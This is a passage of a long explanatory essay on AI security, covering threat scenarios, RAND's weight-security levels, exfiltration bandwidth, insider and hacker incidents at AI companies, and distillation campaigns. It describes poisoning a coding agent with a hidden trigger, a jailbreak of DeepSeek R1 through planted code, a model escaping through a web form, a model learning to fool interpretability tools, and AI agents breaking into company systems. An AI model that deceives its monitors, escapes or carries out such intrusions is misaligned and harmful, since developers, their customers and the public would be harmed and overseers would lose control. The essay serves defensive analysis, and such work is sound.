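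Readers also mistake stories for forecasts of when events will happen. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they don't know when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. One critic complained that readers took the story as a warning about competition with China, although Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aren't recommending anything.

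The best reply is that a scenario stands for a family of similar ones. Banerjee and Aarne suggest other ways to trigger the coding agent in their scenario, such as a passphrase that insiders slip into chosen codebases. If one trigger fails, the attackers can use another, so the general claim that someone will poison a coding agent is more likely to be true than any one version of it. But this only helps if the alternatives don't all depend on the same doubtful step. Gwern's story could replace the web form with a dozen other ways out, but every version would still need the leap in ability.

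Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. By their own account, an earlier scenario that one of them wrote in August 2021 got many things wrong but correctly predicted broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This is some evidence that detailed scenarios can be informative, though Kokotajlo and colleagues chose which correct predictions to mention.

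### Dramatic attacks and dull ones

Stories tend to be about dramatic attacks. *Threat Models (AI)* lists dozens of posts about how AI could go wrong, and most of the titles concern AI takeover or misaligned goals. Few mention theft or tampering. But ordinary attacks already do a lot of damage. The WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million (Bales, 2025, *A polycrisis threat model for AI*). A company that prepares only for a runaway superintelligence may neglect the software updates that would stop a common criminal.

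However, the entry points in all three stories are ordinary: a web form, an employee's credentials and a deceptive email. A company that took the stories seriously would still start with basic security measures.

I think the more serious problem is that a story usually follows one culprit through one chain of events.

Some failures don't fit easily into the form of a heist. Chin points to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complicated system combine in unforeseen ways. Bales considers a catastrophe with no central attacker, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms make each other worse.

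A system may be unsafe even if nobody can think of a plausible way to attack it. Ladish and Heim want developers to look for weaknesses even when they can't see how anyone would exploit them. In one of their examples, a developer's tools for reading a model's internal workings repeatedly show that the model says things it represents as false. The developer uses the tools' output to train the model to stop. Ladish and Heim regard this as a failure to think like an attacker, presumably because the training could teach the model to fool the tools instead.

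### The demand for a demonstration

People who work in security often ask for a demonstration before they believe an attack works. For example, a researcher who claims to have found a hole in a program is normally expected to supply code that exploits it. This demand is healthy because it filters out attacks that sound clever but don't work. All three stories are speculation by that standard.

People can demonstrate many of the steps in a catastrophic scenario, even though nobody can safely demonstrate the whole thing. Banerjee and Aarne report that a lone researcher got past the safeguards of the model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code. They also want the US government to organise exercises in which teams from intelligence agencies test AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison leading models. If a well-funded team failed repeatedly, that would be a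 reason to worry less about the scenario. If it succeeded, that would show the attack can work, but not that a state would carry it out or that the later harm would follow.

### Attack trees and failure analysis

Security engineers have a more systematic tool, the attack tree. They put the attacker's goal at the top and draw the ways of reaching it as branches below. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that are all required.

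Suppose an attacker wants to steal a model's weights from a data centre. They have to reach the servers and move the weights out. To reach the servers, they can bribe an administrator for $2 million, break in through a supplier for $5 million or trick an AI agent with access for $1 million. Moving the weights out costs another $500,000, so the cheapest attack costs $1.5 million. (These figures are invented.) If the company makes its agents impossible to trick, the attacker bribes an administrator instead, and the cost rises only to $2.5 million. If the company instead makes moving the weights out ten times as expensive, every route costs $4.5 million more, and the cheapest attack costs $6 million.

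A scenario follows one path through such a tree and continues past the attacker's goal to the resulting harm. The tree also shows the alternatives, which helps when a story has made one route seem inevitable. But it contains only the branches that somebody thought of, and it usually stops once the attacker has succeeded, so it gives little information about what else a thief needs to cause harm or whether anyone can undo the damage.

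Failure analysis in engineering often starts with a single part. An engineer asks what would happen if a valve stuck, how anyone would find out, and what else would fail as a result. Bales compares his work on AI to NASA's studies of how a space mission could go wrong. NASA looks for failures that are plausible enough to explore or guard against, and doesn't try to prove that they will happen.

Asking whether a scenario is plausible is fairer than asking whether it will come true, but it is also a low standard. There are more plausible failures than any company can afford to prevent, so plausibility is a better reason to study a failure than to spend heavily on preventing it. Bales also states his assumptions openly and asks what would follow from them. He assumes, for example, that change stays slow enough for people to keep up and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. Those assumptions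 rule out Gwern's story from the start, so someone who disagrees with Gwern can say exactly where, without arguing about details such as web forms.

### What makes a scenario useful

A useful scenario contains at least one step that people can test and suggests at least one defence that would prevent the harm. Chin maps the path from hazard to harm in order to find measures that fit each stage.

The Agent-2 theft scenario does well by this standard. The 25 servers, each sending a gigabyte per second, could move a 3-terabyte file in two minutes. If the data centre limited its total outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes per second, the transfer would take about three and a half days, which would give guards time to respond to an alarm. Dean considers restricting fast outgoing connections the main challenge in protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders. Engineers can find out whether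 a working data centre could tolerate such a limit, and they can test the alarms by trying to sneak out a dummy file of the same size.

The story of the coding agent also suggests a test that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, in which developers plant known malicious samples in their own training data to see whether the filters catch them. If the filters fail, the developer can still examine the finished model for hidden behaviour or monitor it in use. Customers can have models from different developers check each other's code, which could stop the attack even after the poisoning has worked.

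Nobody can test the overnight leap in Gwern's story in the same way. But a developer can decide whether a model in training needs live internet access, and check that an alarm goes off when 50 terabytes leave its network, without first deciding how likely that leap is. These measures would also help against a human thief, though they might not contain a model that had become far more capable than the people who designed the measures.

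## Theft of the model's weights

To profit from a stolen model, a thief has to reach the weights, copy them out of the data centre, get them running on other machines and put them to use. The developer has most control over the first two steps, because the others happen on machines it doesn't own.

Much of the public discussion of those two steps goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 with Sella Nevo as first author. It covers only theft of the weights, not tampering, sabotage or misuse through the public interface. Nevo and his co-authors gave two reasons for this. The weights contain the result of all the expensive parts of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They are also easier to guard than the model's design, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Many engineers need to know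 the design, but few people need to read the raw file of weights, so a company can require its staff to use software that returns the model's answers without giving them access to the file.

### Reaching the weights

RAND interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies and six were national security officials. From these interviews and published sources, Nevo and his co-authors compiled a list of ways to get at the weights. They kept a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret. The final list has 38 methods in nine categories:

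- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a second, less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the model's software run code
- eavesdropping, or getting data out of networks with no outside connection
- physical break-ins, up to and including a military takeover
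- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people

Many of these methods are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began when an attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update.

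A strong defence against one method does little against the others. A company might encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have them stolen because a researcher left another copy on an ordinary server. The number of copies therefore matters, as does the number of places that need one. RAND considers five such places: training, research, the company's internal use, the public interface, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model for itself.

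The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method is for each grade of attacker. A score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds than that. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%.

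The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The scores for states are the least certain, because the experts disagreed most about them. RAND suspects that the scores are too low, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but nobody outside national security circles can check it.

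### Five grades of attacker and five security levels

Nevo and his co-authors at RAND sort attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", based on resources and skills, and define a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of that grade and below. They also list the minimum measures they think each level requires, and the table gives a few examples.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
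|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Logins with a second proof of identity, access logs, software updates |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
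| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, bans on devices near the machines, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Level 5 would require a company to keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. The company would have to make its own hardware and software or get them from an extremely reliable source. Its machines would need protection against side channels. For instance, they could take the same time over every answer so that the timing reveals nothing. If a critical system failed, engineers could not plug in an outside device to find the fault, because security would take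 priority over keeping the service running. The company would also have to protect its executives and other people who handle sensitive material.

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The exception for customers' copies is a particular problem because a company sells a model by letting people reach it over the internet. Nevo and his co-authors didn't think existing products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and answer queries without releasing them.

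The experts disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights should be cut to the low tens of people, which some insisted on and others thought unnecessary or unworkable. A company can partly avoid this choice by restricting access to the weights file to very few people while still letting many use the model.

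The levels have become common shorthand, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have adapted them to the protection of training methods. The levels may also need updating. Nevo has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If a criminal group can use a model to find flaws that once only a state's specialists could find, a system built to stop criminals will need some of the protections that RAND reserved for defending against states.

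### Where the developers stand

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached, because companies keep their threat models largely private. RAND accepts that companies couldn't responsibly publish all the details.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In May 2025 the company announced that it had put the third level, ASL-3, into effect. Greenblatt, in *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the level's security requirements about a week before. The revised ASL-3 no longer required protection against theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was less sure, because the company hadn't explained which systems it meant and outsiders didn't know how many employees could get access to them.

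RAND's level 3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, but the revised ASL-3 doesn't require protection against employees who work closely with the weights. A company could therefore meet the revised ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3. There may be good reasons to exclude these employees, since they are the hardest people to defend against, but they are also the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

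OpenAI's technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face includes a plan to harden the company's research infrastructure. It covers tighter control of networks and access, sandboxes for running code, several layers of defence, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. RAND lists similar measures, many of them at level 3. Carrying out the plan should also make it harder for human thieves to reach the weights, but a plan is weaker evidence of security than a test in which outsiders try and fail to steal a dummy file.

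In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to AI companies, asking each whether it believes it can "robustly secure model weights" and how it vets and monitors people with privileged access (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They wanted written answers by 26 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that identical letters went to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, and that the senators were worried about employees with ties to China. That focus is narrow, since people with no such ties also take bribes. A company could truthfully say that it can stop criminals from stealing its weights, but a claim that it could stop every state would contradict what RAND found two years earlier.

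### Copying the weights out

Large models take time to move, which helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, about 9.3 days.

| Speed of the connection | Half a terabyte | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
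|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

Whether copying the weights takes two hours or nine days could decide whether the theft succeeds. A night shift may not have looked at the alarm within two hours, but nine days gives a security team time to investigate and cut the connection. An incomplete copy is much less useful than its share of the file suggests, because each layer of the network works on the output of the layer before it.

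A limit on outgoing traffic can be useful because a language model's ordinary output is small. At about six bytes per English word, 10 megabits per second carries roughly 200,000 words every second, and a terabyte holds about 170 billion words. A research cluster whose staff only need to read text from the model could run under a strict limit with little disruption.

A public service's traffic is harder to limit. Suppose the service has 1,000 servers, each with a copy of the model and its own limit of 10 megabits per second. A thief who controls all of them can take a thousandth of the file from each and finish in 13 minutes. The spies in *AI 2027* split the job this way. To prevent this, the company has to limit the servers' combined traffic, but a service with millions of users may need far more than 10 megabits per second, especially if it produces images or video. The experts RAND consulted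 had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind.

A thief can also try to get around the limit by shrinking the file. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one halves the file's size, though the model will probably work a little less well. Disguising the weights as ordinary answers doesn't speed up the theft, because disguised data still counts towards the total. An intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit that exists only in software, which is a reason to build it into hardware, as RAND recommends from level 4.

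A limit on the network does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can easily hold a terabyte. Level 4 therefore bans devices near the machines, and level 5 requires rules that would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

The limit also does not prevent theft if nobody is watching. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers such as states go undiscovered for years, and an attacker can take a terabyte at 1 megabit per second in about three months. By then the developer may have a better model, so the limit can make the stolen weights less valuable even if nobody notices the theft.

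Encryption protects weights in storage, but a model can't ordinarily run while its weights are encrypted, so an intruder on a machine running the model may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted and lets only approved code read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't yet ready for everyday use in AI.

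### Running the copy

The thief now has a very large file of numbers. RAND names only two things the thief still lacks: the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and the computing power to run the model. The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the file, or steal it separately, which is easier than stealing the weights.

A thief can need a modest or an enormous amount of computing power, depending on what they want to do. If one chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, a one-terabyte model needs at least ten chips, plus some room for working memory, which a criminal group could rent. RAND estimated that running a model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a million words would cost less than $7. But that is the cost on well-run machines shared by many users, and a thief with ten chips and one user would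 pay much more per word.

A state that wants the model to do the work of a large research staff needs far more chips. If each copy needs ten chips, a state with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 copies, while a group with 20 chips could run two. This is the main reason the same stolen file is worth more to some thieves than to others.

The thief also needs serving software, which spreads the model across the chips and passes requests through it. Free programs do this for common designs. For an unusual design, or for chips that the developer didn't use, the thief's engineers would have to write some of the software. The thief would also need the model's tokenizer, the table that converts text into the units the model works with. These requirements probably wouldn't stop a state or a rival company, but they could delay a small group for weeks or leave it with a model that runs too slowly to be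 useful.

### What the thief gains

A developer trains its model to refuse some requests. When people use the model through the public interface, the developer may also check questions and answers with separate programs, keep logs and close suspicious accounts. These additional safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. The copy keeps the trained refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training, and can make as many attempts as necessary without anyone watching.

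Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, except that the theft may stay secret. When a developer publishes a model, defenders know it is available and can study it and prepare. After a theft, the thief may be the only one who knows that a new attacker has the model.

Whoever steals the model can also train it further. A military laboratory, for example, could train it on its own secret documents. The laboratory would still fall behind when the developer released a successor, unless it stole that model too or obtained the training methods and learned to build one itself.

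The developer can't take back or repair a stolen copy. If researchers later find that the model gives dangerous advice in response to some odd phrase, the developer can fix its own version but not the stolen one. Even a thief who agreed to destroy the file could not prove that no other copy existed. The developer can only prepare for what the thief might do. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use its own copy to find them first and warn the companies affected.

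### A state, a criminal group and a public leak

A rival state can do the most with the weights, because it has chips, engineers and a use for thousands of copies. It also has good reason to keep them to itself, since publishing them would give everyone else the same advantage. The model therefore doesn't spread further, but the state may use it to develop weapons, spy and train other models. A defender would rarely see direct evidence of these uses.

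A criminal group could make money from stolen weights by running the model to write attack code, selling the file or threatening to publish it. For now, criminals seem to find it easier to steal access to an AI service and sell that, an attack known as LLMjacking, in which the victim pays for the computing. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* relays a finding by Google that one Chinese actor cost its victims more than $100,000 in this way. A stolen account comes with chips, software and staff, which a thief of the weights would have to provide. But the developer can close the account, so a group that needs the model for a long time, or for something the developer would notice, would still prefer the weights.

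After a public leak, anyone can download the model, including states and criminals that could never have stolen it. RAND notes that guarding the remaining copies is then pointless. Most people who download the model will do nothing harmful with it, and many can't run it. But if a model can help one person do great damage, a leak is the worst of the three outcomes, because it gives the most people access. If the main danger is a shift of power between states, a secret theft by one state may be worse, since a leak also helps its rivals.

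Congressman Ro Khanna drew the same distinction in letters to five AI companies in autumn 2026. He wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a click. The claim about China is too strong. China would have the model, but without enough chips it could not use it as widely as its American owner does. When the next model came out, China would have to steal again or catch up by itself. The claim about non-state groups holds only if the model can help a small group cause a catastrophe and the group has the machines to run it.

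### The record so far

According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND does count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A language model from Meta appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model reportedly close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked.

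Newer evidence hasn't changed this picture much. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to access their weights, and asked how they protect them. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters' French translation of its story, reports that few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

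The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI come closest to a new case. The company first said it had found no sign of access to customers' models. According to TechRadar, it later said the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese trade site DoNews, describes the incomplete models as the weights of unfinished models. If that is right and the intruders kept copies, criminals have now stolen weights.

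Even so, this falls far short of the theft of a leading model. The models belonged to customers of a hosting company, and Fireworks believes the intruders wanted access to AI services that they could resell. They seem to have come across the weights along the way. The case is more useful as a warning about suppliers, because a customer could have secured its own systems perfectly and still had its model stolen from the supplier's machines. It also shows that a company may not know in the first few days what an intruder has reached.

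The short record of known thefts is fairly good evidence that leaks are rare, because people notice when a famous model appears for download. It is weaker evidence about criminals, who may sell a file privately, although an attempt to extort money from a large company tends to come out. It provides little evidence about states. A state that had stolen a leading model would try to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not have noticed, or might prefer not to announce it. So the lack of confirmed cases does not show whether states have never succeeded or have succeeded once or twice without getting caught.

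### If free models are only months behind

Thieves may have little reason to steal a model when a free one almost as good will be available in a few months. If chips are scarce, they may also be unable to make much use of a better model.

The first half of this objection has become stronger. Rescorla estimated that the gap had historically been six months to a year. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that it rivals what Anthropic and OpenAI offer. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that "near-frontier performance" was one reason American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The committee wants the United States to build a competitor to these models, so it has some reason to stress how good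 they are. Still, on this evidence the gap may now be about six months or less, at least for ordinary business tasks.

Suppose that open-weight models catch up with a new model six months after its release. Stealing the new model on release day gives the thief a six-month lead over anything available to download, but stealing it five months after release gives a lead of only one month. Most criminals would then do better to wait for an open-weight equivalent, and a state would have to decide whether one month is worth the risk of exposing its spies.

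A shortage of chips further reduces the value of stolen weights. A state that runs a stolen model on its own chips has to take those chips from other uses. It gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best model it already had, which may be small if its own developers are close behind.

However, people can measure the gap only between released models, and a thief can steal an unreleased one. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before release, and open-weight models catch up six months after release, a thief who steals it on the first day of internal use has it ten months before an open-weight equivalent exists. Thieves would also be most interested in a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. An open-weight equivalent of that model might not appear for a long time, especially if other developers made the same decision.

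A thief may be able to do serious harm with a stolen model even if free models match it within a few months. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is most useful to an attacker before defenders have used a similar model to repair them, so the attacker could do most of the damage in the first weeks. A few months' lead would matter even more if models became able to do much of the work of AI research. The thief could then use the stolen model to build a better one before free models caught up, and the thief's lead might grow instead of fading.

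Some uses of a stolen model need very few chips. Generating research for a whole country takes a large data centre, but planning one attack or designing one weapon might take only a few copies of the model running for a few weeks, which a shortage of chips would not prevent. A shortage protects best against uses that need huge numbers of copies, such as replacing a large part of a country's workforce.

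The calculation also assumes a single theft. An intruder who stays in the network can steal each new model as it appears, and would have the company's best model for as long as the intrusion lasted, even if each stolen file quickly lost its value. When a company discovers a theft, it may therefore be more urgent to find out whether the thief still has access than to work out what the stolen file was worth.

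## Theft of training methods and copying through the interface

A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but a thief who learns how a developer trains its models can use that knowledge for several generations of models. Training methods are the unpublished techniques and know-how that let a developer build a better model with the same hardware. They include ways of choosing and ordering the data, settings that keep a long training run from failing, and exercises that teach a model to reason. Notes on failed experiments are valuable too, since a rival who reads them can avoid wasting computing time on the same mistakes.

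Training methods, like a model's design, are harder to guard than its weights. A useful idea about training may fit in a few sentences, so a researcher can reveal it in conversation. A company also can't hide a method from the researchers who are meant to improve it.

The owner of a training method may never learn that someone stole it. If a rival's next model is surprisingly good, the rival may have stolen the method, but it may also have come up with the same idea independently, hired someone who knew it, or read about it in a paper.

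### What a better method is worth

Suppose a rival has 10,000 chips and can't buy more. With the methods it knows, it would need 200 days to train a model that matches the leading one. (These figures are invented.) If it steals a method that gives the same result with half the computing, it can match the leading model in 100 days. Or it can train for the full 200 days and get a model that would have taken 400 days with the old method.

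For a rival with 10,000 chips, stealing a method that halves the computing needed for training is worth another 10,000 chips. The benefit grows with the rival's hardware, so if it later gets 50,000 chips, they will do the work of 100,000. Three such methods that don't overlap would let each chip do the work of eight. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, or doubled about every five months, so one such method is worth about five months of that growth. It matters most to developers who can't get enough chips.

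Training methods rarely transfer neatly from one developer to another. A technique that halves the computation needed on the owner's chips may save less on other chips or in a model of a different design. Written instructions may also leave out what their users know only from practice, so a thief may gain more by recruiting one of those users than by copying the document.

### Intruders and insiders

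In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, has called it a "major security incident". TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* relays a New York Times report in which unnamed company sources said the hacker accessed only an employee discussion forum. These accounts are compatible, because employees are likely to discuss training methods in such a forum. But they don't show whether the hacker took anything that would help a rival train a model.

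The best-proven theft happened at Google. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former software engineer there, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI to benefit China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the material as documents on AI chip technology, which Ding wanted for a startup in China. The verdict shows that an insider can take a great deal of know-how, but this know-how seems to have been mostly about the machines used to train models and less about the training itself.

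On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The case has not reached a verdict. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the thumb-sized device was plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. Investigators think he installed it around 28 September, and OpenAI found it on 30 September. According to a court filing described by Reuters, Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI startup in Saudi Arabia.

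OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, adds that neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of any leak. The device was discovered after two days, which also limits what it could have recorded. But the FBI says that executives often discussed confidential technical matters in that room, and someone who recorded such a discussion could learn about them without copying any files. The FBI also alleges that Alfozan got back into the room on 5 October, after OpenAI had restricted his access to parts of the office.

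Two security startups have also shown how close an outsider can get. Hacktron AI said that on 25 July 2026 its researchers got into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees and from there into the company's internal code. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. They said they stopped without studying or downloading the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. OpenAI thanked them and paid $6,500, probably far less than a less scrupulous intruder could have made by selling what they found. OpenAI's response leaves little reason to doubt that they got in.

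The other startup, Cathedral Systems, broke into Anthropic's Slack in 2026. Its human researchers failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral says it could reach Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirms that Cathedral accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but says it cut off the access the same day and that Cathedral didn't reach source code or weights.

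Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, while Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, called the finding serious. Both Cathedral and Anthropic have a stake in how serious the finding appears, since Cathedral sells security services to federal agencies and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

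Anthropic and OpenAI both reassured people that nobody had taken weights or source code, which a company can check fairly well from its access logs. It is much harder to check whether a few messages or an hour of conversation revealed a valuable training method, and neither company's reassurance rules that out.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The Reuters investigation also describes years of internal complaints about security at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that some employees had raised concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some left meetings with leaders believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

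One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may have deterred some intruders, but an AI agent can search through it quickly. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

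OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain all its code or critical details of its models. Three people had said OpenAI did not regularly review the security of its internal tools, and the company said it now does.

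The critics are anonymous, and much of what they describe is in the past. But Hacktron reached the same repository in July 2026, which supports their complaint that a single employee's account gave access to too much. OpenAI also seems to have accepted part of the criticism. According to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

Tighter secrecy also has drawbacks. AI companies have kept a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps people combine ideas. This openness may also help employees notice and report dangers. If a company restricts access to its methods to protect them from spies, the employees most likely to object to something reckless may not see them either. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three published a letter arguing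 that such abrupt dismissals could make colleagues less willing to raise safety concerns.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through the public interface, without access to the company's code or staff. In distillation, the rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions and collects the answers, along with any working the model shows. The rival then removes the bad answers, for instance by running any code they contain or checking the sums, and trains its own model to produce the good ones.

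Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy programmer. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the 16 billion tokens would cost $320,000 at a hypothetical price of $20 per million, compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model.

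The copy learns how the stronger model handles the kinds of questions in the collection. If those are all about programming, it may get much better at programming without learning any chemistry. It also picks up the stronger model's mistakes wherever the filtering misses them. It doesn't necessarily pick up the refusals, since a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep them.

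Distillation doesn't give the copier the weights, and it reveals only a little about how the original developer trained the model. The copier still needs a capable model of its own to train, and has to collect new answers when the original developer releases a better model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar argument from White House official Michael Kratsios, who thinks distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation.

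### The advisory of September 2026

The most detailed public accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory released on 8 September by three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The table gives some of the details. Its entry on the purpose of Z.AI's campaign comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

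| Company | Period | Some of the models it allegedly copied | Some of the abilities it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | Legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
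| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies send requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which disguise where the requests come from. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another.

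The agencies say that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, but the token counts alone can't show that. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny fraction. A small number of well-chosen worked solutions can still improve a model a lot, but outsiders would need to compare versions trained with and without them to know how much they helped.

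Some details in the advisory also raise questions. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published.

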